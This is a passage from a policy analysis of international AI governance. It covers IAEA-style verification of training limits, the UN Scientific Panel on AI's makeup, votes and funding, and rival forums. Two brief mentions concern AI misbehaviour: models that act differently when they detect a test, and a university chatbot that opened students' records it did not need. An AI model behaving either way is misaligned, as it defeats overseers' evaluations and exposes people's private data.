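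Military use is harder to deal with. Armies can use the same chips and often the same models as companies, and no major power is likely to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre. Governments could exempt these sites, as they exempted military AI from the Panel's work, but a developer could then move a forbidden training run into one. Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap, because a state may withdraw material from inspection to fuel submarine reactors. That gap has mattered little so far because few countries want nuclear submarines, whereas nearly every large army wants AI.

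In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin, an analyst at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gave several of these reasons for doubting that an AI counterpart to the IAEA would appear. Developers may keep their best work secret, and the technology has many users and spreads quickly into other systems. He also thinks a lot depends on the Pentagon, which understands how hard AI is to control. According to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he considers a comprehensive ban practically impossible to verify.

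He is probably right about a comprehensive ban, since inspectors would have to watch every computer that could run a model. But his argument does not rule out a narrower restriction. Inspectors checking for training runs above 10²⁷ operations can ignore ordinary users, just as the IAEA ignores hospitals with small radioactive sources when it looks for diverted plutonium.

### No agreed limit to check

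Governments have not yet chosen a limit, and some of the proposed limits would be much easier to check than others. A limit on computing is the simplest because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but the amount of computing is a crude guide to danger. A small model trained on the genetics of viruses might be dangerous, while some large models are harmless. A limit on what models can do would address the danger more directly, but inspectors would have to rely on tests, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test.

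Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, because nearly every government has already renounced such weapons. It would also be among the hardest to verify, because a dangerous request to a model may look much like a vaccine researcher's question, and someone could violate the ban on a single laptop. Negotiators might therefore sign the ban first and have inspectors check something else, such as whether developers test if a model can help make biological weapons before they release it.

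### What inspectors could not fix

Even with better verification, states would still have to decide what to do about a country caught cheating. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), the policy researcher Akash Wasil looks at how the IAEA and the OPCW have dealt with violations. He concludes from the American withdrawal from the 2015 Iran deal that such agreements depend on the major powers' continued support, however good the inspectors are.

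The OPCW has broader powers than the IAEA in some respects. It can send inspectors to any member state and begin a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the ban on chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria from harsher measures at the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024, the OPCW did not open an official investigation.

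Enforcement would be harder for an AI agency than it is for the IAEA. The United States and China have most of the leading AI developers, and both can veto Security Council action. If inspectors found a banned training run in either country, that country could block the Council's response. Other countries could still impose their own trade restrictions, but few could do without American or Chinese technology.

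Wasil still sees a purpose in an agreement, which is to give scientists time to learn how to control advanced AI, perhaps in a joint international laboratory, so it would not have to be permanent. That is a fair reply, and North Korea's 1994 nuclear freeze, which held for eight years, suggests how long an imperfect deal can last. But chip factories would keep running in the meantime. Unless the agreement also limited the stock of chips, a country that left after eight years could start a far larger training run than it could have at the beginning.

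### Certifying regulators instead

Robert Trager and his colleagues proposed a less intrusive system in 2023, modelled partly on aviation. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met a common standard. Members could put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and refuse to sell them specialised chips. The chip restrictions would add force to the system because so few countries can supply the most advanced chips.

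Only a company's national regulator would see its secrets, so other countries would have to trust that regulator. Careless aviation regulation eventually shows in airlines' safety records, and passengers of many nationalities have an interest in knowing about it. A careless AI regulator might approve dangerous models for years before anything went wrong, especially if its government wanted the country's leading AI company to beat foreign competitors. The international organisation would have to re-examine some of the regulator's cases itself, which would require access to some company secrets.

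Trager's plan also needs a regulator to certify. In September 2026 Lehane was still asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI presents American rules as the foundation of an international system, and *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes state laws as the groundwork for a "US-led global framework". Until Congress acts, the United States, which has the most advanced developers, would struggle to qualify under any strict version of the plan.

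The companies also disagree about what a regulator should be able to do. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, gives an evaluator the job of testing models but no power to block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts this with Anthropic's framework, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. If the international standard followed OpenAI's version, a certificate would show that a country had tested its models, but not that it had kept the dangerous ones off the market.

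August, who audits AI systems, would start with three national laws. The first would require developers to register their most advanced models before release, the second would require them to report incidents by a fixed deadline, and the third would let independent auditors examine testing as well as finished products. She includes testing because the Hugging Face break-in began there. She also describes a smaller incident from her own work, in which a university chatbot began opening students' personal records it did not need. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record, so nobody else could learn from it.

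Her plan does not require any company to slow down, and one country can adopt it without waiting for others. It would not reassure a rival government, which would see only what the first country chose to share. Still, national registers and incident reports would give an international certifier something to examine, and they would be worth having even if the certifier were never created. Industry standards could also help. OpenAI supports a body called Appia that aims to make safety practices work across companies and jurisdictions, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Companies can abandon voluntary standards under competitive pressure, which is why analysts at the Brookings Institution want the G7 to insist on enforceable ones, SiliconANGLE reports.

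### Which nuclear conditions AI shares

The largest AI training runs depend on advanced chips, which are scarce and which inspectors can count. Many countries also want advanced chips and models they cannot make themselves, so access to these could be offered in return for accepting inspection. The same two conditions, a scarce input that can be counted and something to offer in return, did a lot to make nuclear safeguards possible. Both may weaken for AI as training gets cheaper and capable models spread.

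Governments agree less about the danger of AI than about that of nuclear weapons. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do, but experts still disagree about whether and when AI could cause a comparable disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face has made the warnings harder to dismiss, and in September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. But the United States told the meeting that it opposed any "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Without American consent, a treaty would leave out most of the world's computing power.

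The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required much less of the strongest countries than an AI treaty would. The United States and the Soviet Union could support it because they gave up little and it kept other countries from catching up. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the United States and China, the countries best able to refuse. If it inspected only other countries, it might slow the spread of dangerous models, but it could not inspect the most advanced ones.

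As a more modest start, governments that control exports of advanced chips could make inspection a condition of sale, much as nuclear suppliers had the IAEA inspect their exports before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Buyers would have a reason to agree, and engineers could test whether chip counts and power readings work in practice. But this would cover only exported chips and miss the large clusters inside the United States.

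## Which experts and which states take part

Two Americans sit on the Panel even though their government voted against appointing its members. Experts join a scientific body as individuals, so the body can still draw on knowledge from a country whose government objects to it. An agency that makes or enforces rules needs the governments themselves to take part. Even with American experts on its staff, its inspectors could not enter an American data centre without the US government's consent.

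### How the UN chose 40 experts

The UN's open call drew more than 2,600 candidates for 40 places. The ITU, ODET and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) reviewed them, and Guterres recommended 40 names, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The General Assembly then voted on the list as a whole.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, feared that this cap would keep out talented people with dual nationality or overlapping jobs. With 65 candidates for each place, the loss was probably small. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, as do Princeton and ETH Zurich.

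The cap on nationality is weaker than it looks because many researchers work abroad. Eight members list a post at a US university, but only two of them represent the United States on the list. A government worried about American influence could reasonably consider both numbers.

Rahimi-Midani reports that Iran wanted governments to control the selection. Governments got less control than that, because they had to vote on Guterres's 40 names as a single list. Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov, a Russian who holds a senior post at the state-owned bank Sberbank, but it could not vote against him alone, so it abstained on the whole list. A single list makes it harder for governments to trade objections to each other's scientists, but a government that objects to one name may withhold its vote from the whole Panel.

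### Who the members are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page says that the 40 come from all five UN regions but does not give totals. Counting the names by nationality, and placing Israel and Türkiye in the Western group as the UN does for elections, gives this result:

| UN region | Member states | Share of states | Panel members | Share of the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 8 | 20% |
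| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 28% | 10 | 25% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12% | 3 | 8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 4 | 10% |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 29 | 15% | 15 | 38% |

The Western group has two and a half times as many members as it would if seats were divided in proportion to the number of states in each group. Even so, 19 of the 40 members come from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Women hold 19 of the 40 seats.

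Twenty-eight members work mainly at universities, seven at companies (including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft), three at public research organisations and two at non-profit or news organisations. Several have more than one job, so another count might differ slightly.

Most of the Panel's forty members are computer scientists. Only one member's entry, that of Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, mentions a career in economics, although AI's effect on jobs is one of the questions the Panel said it could not answer with confidence. A better balance of regions would not have given the Panel a labour economist. The members are spread over seven domains, with an average of fewer than six people in each.

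Nationality is also a poor guide to where someone works. Four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States. They may still know conditions at home very well, and one of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. But a health official in Ouagadougou who wants to know whether a diagnostic tool works during power cuts might learn more from someone who uses it there.

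### How the IPCC widened its authorship

The IPCC's elected scientists selected 721 people from 90 countries for the Sixth Assessment's author teams, and 664 people from 111 countries for the Seventh's. The share from developing countries or former communist economies in transition rose from 44% to 51%, and the share of women rose from 33% to 46%.

The IPCC took more than three decades to reach that balance, while the Panel came close with its first list. The comparison is slightly unfair to the IPCC, because a selection committee can balance 40 places more easily than 664. The IPCC also needs specialists in subjects such as Antarctic ice, and some regions have hardly any.

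Even a balanced team of authors has to rely on studies written mostly by scientists in rich countries, including many of the studies about poor countries. An author from Uganda can point out that a chapter has ignored African conditions, but cannot fill the gap if nobody has studied them. The Panel has the same difficulty with AI, since it cannot do its own research either.

The Panel's size also limits who can take part. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, so 156 UN member states have no national on it. Working groups and outside reviewers could involve many more people without changing the Panel's membership.

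### How the IAEA fills its board

Every member government can attend the IPCC's plenary. The IAEA also has a conference of all its members, but its 35-state Board of Governors decides safeguards cases. The agency's Statute reserves some Board seats for countries with advanced nuclear industries.

Each year the IAEA's outgoing Board designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has none of these ten, the Board adds the most advanced member state there. This usually fills 13 seats on the new Board. The conference elects member states to the other 22 seats for two-year terms, with a quota for each region.

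Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can reappoint them, so the leading nuclear states in effect have permanent seats. They do not have vetoes, and a simple majority decides most questions, including whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement.

The arrangement keeps the countries that know most about nuclear technology on the Board and lets a newcomer replace a country that has fallen behind. It also leaves existing members to judge which countries are "advanced". In 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa for the African seat, although South Africa had the more developed nuclear industry. Governments were objecting to apartheid, which was a good reason but not a technical one.

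The rule is also hard to change. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

### The same rule applied to AI

If governments created an AI agency that copied this rule and used computing power to measure how advanced each state is, the United States and China would take the first two of the ten seats. By the Panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the leading computing power and China about 15%.

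The other eight seats go to countries that share the remaining 10%, an average of at most 1.25% each. With shares that small, one company's decision about where to build a data centre could move a country several places up the ranking. Governments would also have to decide whether an American company's cluster in Abu Dhabi counts for the United Arab Emirates or the United States.

As a hypothetical example, the eight could be Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The list would then include no country from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, or South-East Asia and the Pacific, so the board would add one from each of these four regions. The board would have 36 seats, 14 designated and 22 elected, and a majority would be 19 votes.

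The United States and China have two of those votes and 90% of the computing power. The other 34 governments could order an inspection that neither country wanted, so neither would be likely to join. Changing the voting rule creates different problems:

| A decision needs | United States alone | China alone |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of seats | Cannot pass or block it | Cannot pass or block it |
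| A majority of computing power | Can pass or block it | Cannot pass or block it |
| A majority of seats and a majority of computing power | Can block it | Cannot pass or block it |
| A majority of seats and more than 85% of computing power | Can block it | Can block it |

Only the last rule treats the two countries alike, and it gives each of them a veto over inspections of itself. The IAEA avoided this problem partly because leadership in nuclear technology was less concentrated, and partly because the five nuclear powers did not have to accept the same inspections as other states.

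If the agency instead counted chipmaking, as the IAEA counts uranium production, the Netherlands would qualify for a seat because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan would have an even stronger claim, but it is not a member of the UN and China would oppose its membership. Inspectors might still be allowed into Taiwan, since the IAEA applies safeguards there under an old agreement involving the United States, even though Taiwan has no seat at the IAEA.

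### From consensus to a recorded vote

The Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, and the United States did not ask for a vote. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the consensus sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, said the bloc had been flexible in the negotiations and still expected help building its members' capacity.

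On 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote, so the margin overstates how many governments actively backed the list.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reports that the United States also considered the selection "non-transparent" and would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

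The objection about transparency has some merit. Guterres named the offices that reviewed the candidates, but a government would also need the offices' reasons to understand why one scientist was chosen over another. The argument about authority is weaker because the Panel has no authority. China and Russia together have three of the 40 members, too few to dictate a report that needs broad agreement. The American concern would apply more directly to an agency with inspectors.

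America's European and Asian allies mostly voted in favour, along with China and Russia. Their reasons differed. Uruguay, for the Group of 77, wanted developing countries to help shape the rules and regretted that anyone had called a vote. China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. The EU and Britain stressed scientific independence, and Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements. The UN's summary of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

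President Trump was in office for both decisions, so a change of government cannot explain the reversal. The United States may have seen little harm in a resolution about a future panel, but objected to a list of members that would allow the Panel to start work. The US vote did not stop the appointments, but it gave the members reason to think that the country with the most AI developers might ignore what they wrote.

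### The American withdrawal from the IPCC

The United States had moved to withdraw from the IPCC a month earlier. On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), that directs federal agencies to stop taking part in and funding 66 organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* confirms that the IPCC is one of them. The White House said that many of these bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

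Leaving the IPCC is simpler than leaving a treaty. Trump's memorandum defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can join the IPCC, so a later president could send delegates back without Senate approval.

American scientists can still become IPCC authors without a government nomination. In 2025, when the government was already staying away from IPCC meetings, a group of American universities and the American Geophysical Union began nominating authors through an observer organisation. The IPCC can therefore keep some American expertise, but it has lost the commitment that comes from American delegates approving the summaries. To keep experts from a state that stops taking part, an AI panel would also need a way to receive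 nominations that does not go through governments. The UN's open call provided one.

### What governments did at the first Dialogue

The Geneva meeting in July 2026 was the first international AI forum open to every UN member alongside companies and civil society. The UN counted 163 national delegations, with six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers among them. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance higher, at over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, most of the 118 countries outside the seven earlier initiatives were probably represented.

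Organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions in the preceding six months. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The difference is understandable, because a government without data centres or trained officials has little power over the safety of frontier models but can ask for help with things it does control.

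The United States opposed the Dialogue's existence in February but took part at a working level in Geneva in July. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, describes what CADE calls "emerging areas of convergence". One is that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it. The summary also records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. No delegation had to accept the wording, and the calls for investment are not binding.

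The Dialogue may not last. Participants at a July meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, noted that it currently has a mandate to meet only once more, while the Panel has a three-year remit. They also saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, although some found the discussion abstract.

### The UN week of September 2026

The Center on International Cooperation reports that speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier. Governments argued that week about whether AI needed a new institution.

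On 21 September Norway and Finland published a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by 20 countries and the European Commission. It calls on companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

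Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited some of the signatories by text message. Canada's Mark Carney agreed within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). It describes a club of Western leaders, but the signatories also included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

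By the next day the list had grown to 21 countries, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories therefore had at most a tenth of the leading computing power together. Their declaration showed that a varied group of governments would consider an agency, but their countries had few of the companies it would inspect.

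On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI and would keep its lead over China, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September and asked for more international cooperation than their own government wanted. Sam Altman called for "accurate and speedy" incident reporting and secure channels for sharing the reports. Yoshua Bengio said the dangers were "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). British foreign secretary Ed Miliband said the executives' testimony proved that governments could not leave the problem to the executives.

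In remarks quoted by AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and promoted open-source models. This fits China's interests, since its companies release many such models and American export controls limit its access to chips. Fu did not side with the United States, but he did not back a new agency in the quoted remarks either.

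The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, thought the week's calls for cooperation were too slow. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Aguirre (2026), asked every country to set up its own licensing for advanced AI and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Few countries could do this alone, because they would lose useful software and the excluded company might hardly be affected. The EU and the other signatories together are a much larger market, so a joint refusal to buy would put more pressure on companies than the signatories' share of computing power suggests.

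### A Russian draft splits the Assembly

In November an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft about the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, treats the result as a deep split over who should make rules for AI.

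The explanations of vote suggest narrower concerns. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. The EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks had begun. Mexico voted in favour but wanted governments to respect the mandates they had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poor countries still lacked secure funding to attend the next Dialogue. Many of the 57 had voted to appoint the Panel in February.

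Still, Russia's draft has divided the Assembly on a subject it handled by consensus in 2025. That is a bad sign for the review of the Global Digital Compact, when governments may decide whether the Panel continues.

### Rival forums

Governments that dislike the UN process have plenty of alternatives.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it offers | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | Chinese-led cooperation on AI | Western countries |
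| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 leaders, UN agency heads and executives | Projects on access, infrastructure and trust | Most governments |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Declarations and company pledges | A permanent membership or staff |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries, with wider groups for some AI work | Shared principles, definitions and company reporting | China, as a member |
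| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Secure supplies of chips and minerals | China |

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Shanghai is its likely headquarters. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Some participants at the meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues dismissed it as mostly for show, because few senior leaders signed, few African countries took part and the commitments were vague. They thought China was doing more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models. Mills reports that China also called in October for UN-centred rules, so it is building its own forum while supporting the UN's universal one.

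The ITU's commission, launched in July 2026, includes company executives as well as presidents. Rwanda's Paul Kagame and Salesforce's Marc Benioff co-chair it, and its members include executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission aims to reach the 2.2 billion people still offline. Executives can commit money and equipment, which diplomats usually cannot, but their companies also sell the infrastructure that the commission wants countries to build. The news site Common Dreams expects public scepticism because people have little confidence in large technology companies.

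The AI summits began at Bletchley in 2023, where both the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks. The next hosts changed the guest list and the subject. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Each host can adapt its summit quickly to new developments, but nobody is required to follow up on promises made at the previous one.

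The OECD has a permanent staff and fewer members than the UN. Its 2019 AI principles influenced the G20's, and it collects reports from companies under the G7's voluntary code for AI developers. The G7 updated that reporting scheme in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention it in their texts the following month. OECD staff can still do technical work, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, without leaders' attention at a summit.

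The United States prefers forums where it can choose its partners. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, it signed a statement on AI opportunities with 34 other countries, so it objects to global rules rather than to all cooperation. Some people at the July meeting said many signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

States can still join more than one of these forums. Costa Rica, which helped negotiate the UN resolution, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the first Dialogue, both joined Pax Silica. Kazakhstan also joined it, signed the September declaration and has a member on the ITU's commission. Small countries gain from taking part in several forums, though each new one needs diplomats they may not have.

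### Everyone or a capable few

A scientific panel gains a lot from universal backing and loses little. The Panel's findings don't require anyone's consent, so American opposition could not stop its work. Experts from many places can also notice problems that developers miss, such as errors in languages the developers don't speak. The main drawback is that the report is broader and sometimes shallower.

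The United States and China matter far more than anyone else for a binding limit on training, because an agreement between them would cover about 90% of the leading computing power. The center's account of the September week mentions a narrow deal between them on AI incidents, which shows they can cooperate when the subject is small enough and both would suffer from an accident.

They could not do everything alone. In the earlier example of a world with ten million advanced chips, a banned training run needs about 289,000 of them for 100 days. The other countries' 10% would be a million chips, enough for three such runs at once, and companies could move more chips abroad to escape the limit. Other governments would have to join before long, and they would want something in return.

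The nuclear negotiators worked in roughly that order. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to an 18-nation committee in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons pushed for stronger promises on civilian technology and disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the revised text in June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions. The treaty could take effect without France and China, which stayed out until 1992, but not without the two countries that drafted it.

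Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, hopes to use the group for something similar. Miliband said it would seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, along with Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, so its members have nearly all the computing power and include some of the countries that would otherwise complain of exclusion. It also works by consensus, so President Trump can refuse to agree there just as he can at the UN.

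## Who pays and how independence is protected

The Panel's 40 members are unpaid, and the General Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. It relies on donations and on staff on loan from UN agencies. The IPCC relies on similar support, while the IAEA can bill its member states.

### What each body lives on

| | IAEA | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Assessed dues, which member states must pay | A trust fund of voluntary gifts, mostly from governments | Existing UN budgets, plus voluntary gifts |
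| Rough size | Over €400 million a year, plus a voluntary technical cooperation fund of about €100 million | 5 to 10 million Swiss francs a year | No published figure |
| Experts | Salaried inspectors and analysts | Unpaid authors | Unpaid members |
| Other support | Laboratories and training from governments | Working group offices that host governments pay for | Officials lent by UN agencies |
| Main exposure | A few large payers can hold down the budget or withhold dues | A donor or host can stop at any time | No guaranteed income and very few donors |

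The IPCC's figure leaves out the largest contribution it receives, its authors' time. If each of the 234 people on the 2021 report's team had given a fifth of their working time for three years, they would have contributed about 140 years of work, worth 14 million francs at 100,000 francs a year. Universities and public institutes pay for most of this time through the authors' salaries.

The same is true of the Panel, except that some of its members draw their salaries from companies that sell AI. Unpaid work is also harder for some experts than for others. The American Enterprise Institute's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) warned that scientists in poorer countries, who may already be short of time and money, could struggle to take part.

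### When a payer stops paying

Compulsory dues did not stop the United States from using money to pressure the IAEA. In September 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the agency's general conference rejected Israel's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation and withheld its dues. It returned in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

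A state that owes two years' worth of dues loses its vote, which is why one country on the Board could not vote on Iran in September. Large payers can limit the agency without breaking any rule. From the mid-1980s they kept its budget roughly flat in real terms for most of two decades, although inspectors had more and more material to check. The agency has had to ask for voluntary contributions to fund some extra work. They covered part of the cost of monitoring the 2015 Iran deal, which was about €9 million a year.

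A donor to the IPCC can leave more easily. The United States was historically its largest donor, giving about $2 million a year. When the first Trump administration moved to end the payments in 2017, President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that Europe would cover the gap, which was easy to promise because the sum was small.

Staff are harder to replace than money, because another government can send funds within weeks, but new staff need time to learn how to run a team of several hundred volunteers. In February 2025, NASA ended the contract for staff who supported the IPCC's working group on mitigation. The US government also stopped the group's American co-chair, who was NASA's chief scientist, from attending that month's IPCC meeting in China.

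### A new panel in a cash crisis

In Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", so governments created two new bodies without adding money for them. It also encouraged donations from states, foundations and the private sector, which means an AI company could legally help pay for the Panel.

The UN had little money to spare. The United States owes 22% of its regular budget and has paid late or not at all, and UN rules can require the Secretariat to credit unspent money to members even when some never paid in. At the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* on 4 February 2026, a South African journalist asked Guterres how the UN could support a panel when it was warning that it could run out of money in July, the month of the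 first Dialogue. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", and that he expected governments to pay their dues and change the financial rules. He said "obligations are obligations" when asked why he thought the United States would pay.

He was right about the funding, at least for the first report, in which the Panel's staff thanked its donors and said the Panel could not have done its work without them. Their statement may be partly politeness, but it suggests that existing resources would not have been enough.

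Borrowing staff carries a similar funding risk, because the lending agencies have money troubles too. UNESCO supplied three of the nine officials who served as rapporteurs for the first report, more than any other agency. The United States, which has provided about 8% of UNESCO's budget, is due to leave the agency at the end of December 2026.

### Four donors and no amounts

The United Nations names four donors in the preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Their support included money and in-kind help. The list does not separate the two or give amounts, and none appear to have been published since.

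Spain's €3 million grant to ODET helped start the Lab and was also meant to support the Panel, but neither Spain nor ODET has said how much went to each. Omidyar Network's *Who We Are* gives the organisation's average investment in 2023 and 2024 as $205,000, which is only a very loose guide to the size of its gift.

The resolution asks for voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency". A list of donors' names arguably meets that wording, but it does not show whether a donor paid for a few flights or for half the staff. The size of the contribution matters because a donor who pays for half the staff could stop the next report by withdrawing, while the loss of one who pays for a few flights could go unnoticed.

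### Who runs the secretariat

During the negotiations, governments did not want ODET to be the Panel's secretariat. Tony Oweke, who took part in the talks, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments preferred to draw on all the UN bodies that work on AI, through an existing inter-agency group. They had practical reasons, since UN bodies compete for shrinking donations and, by Oweke's account, fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own. An office that controlled the Panel's support could use the Panel's reports to argue for a larger role.

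In the resulting compromise, ODET coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from the ITU and UNESCO. The preliminary report lists 21 secretariat staff, nine from ODET and 12 from other parts of the UN. But ODET's nine include everyone responsible for coordination, fundraising and communications. The other agencies supplied the rapporteurs, and the United Nations University, a UN research institute, supplied three people who helped with editing and drafting.

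Those three report to the Panel on the substance of the text and to the university on administrative matters. They must also follow the secretariat's timelines and share their work with it. ODET's staff can therefore see drafts but have no power under the arrangement to change them.

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work", and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The members, as UN experts on mission, have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These commitments are clear, and there is no public evidence that anyone has broken them. However, the FAQ allows the secretariat to give "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it, whereas Oweke says governments had wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. The Panel's forty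 members are part-time volunteers with three months to write a report, so they will ask for a lot of support. If the secretariat prepares first drafts, it will have some influence over the final report.

ODET also has policies of its own to promote. It runs the Lab, which suggests ways to make AI rules compatible, and it would probably gain staff and money if governments decided that the UN should do more work on AI. This does not mean ODET has steered the Panel, but it is a good reason to publish who drafted what.

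### The Umeå critique

On 8 July 2026, a week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had asked for trust without showing why it deserved it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accept that the members act in good faith and say they have found no evidence of capture, but object that outsiders cannot check the Panel's independence.

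Critics point out that the report names its donors but not the conditions attached to their gifts, and that members' individual interests are not public. They also find it awkward that a panel worried about the concentration of AI in rich countries relies on money from three rich governments and a private fund whose wealth came from technology. The report gives more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. This could reflect sound scientific judgement or simply who took part, and the Panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects.

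Tucker and colleagues make five proposals:

- publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching decisions when members disagree;
- publish meeting summaries, the evidence that outsiders submit, and the replies to expert comments;
- present competing views where members disagree, with IPCC-style language on confidence;
- publish each member's interests and the size and conditions of each gift, and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision;
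- pay for the Panel from pooled or ring-fenced money, and build a firewall between its scientific work and the secretariat.

The Panel could adopt the proposals on methods, records and disagreement on its own. Tucker and colleagues say changes to funding, conflict-of-interest rules and the secretariat are up to governments and the UN.

Governments have no vote on the Panel's text, so the critique goes too far when it treats as unclear whether they can filter the findings as they do at the IPCC. Its criticism of undisclosed interests is much stronger. Members must already declare their interests and keep the declarations up to date, so the UN has the information and has chosen not to publish it.

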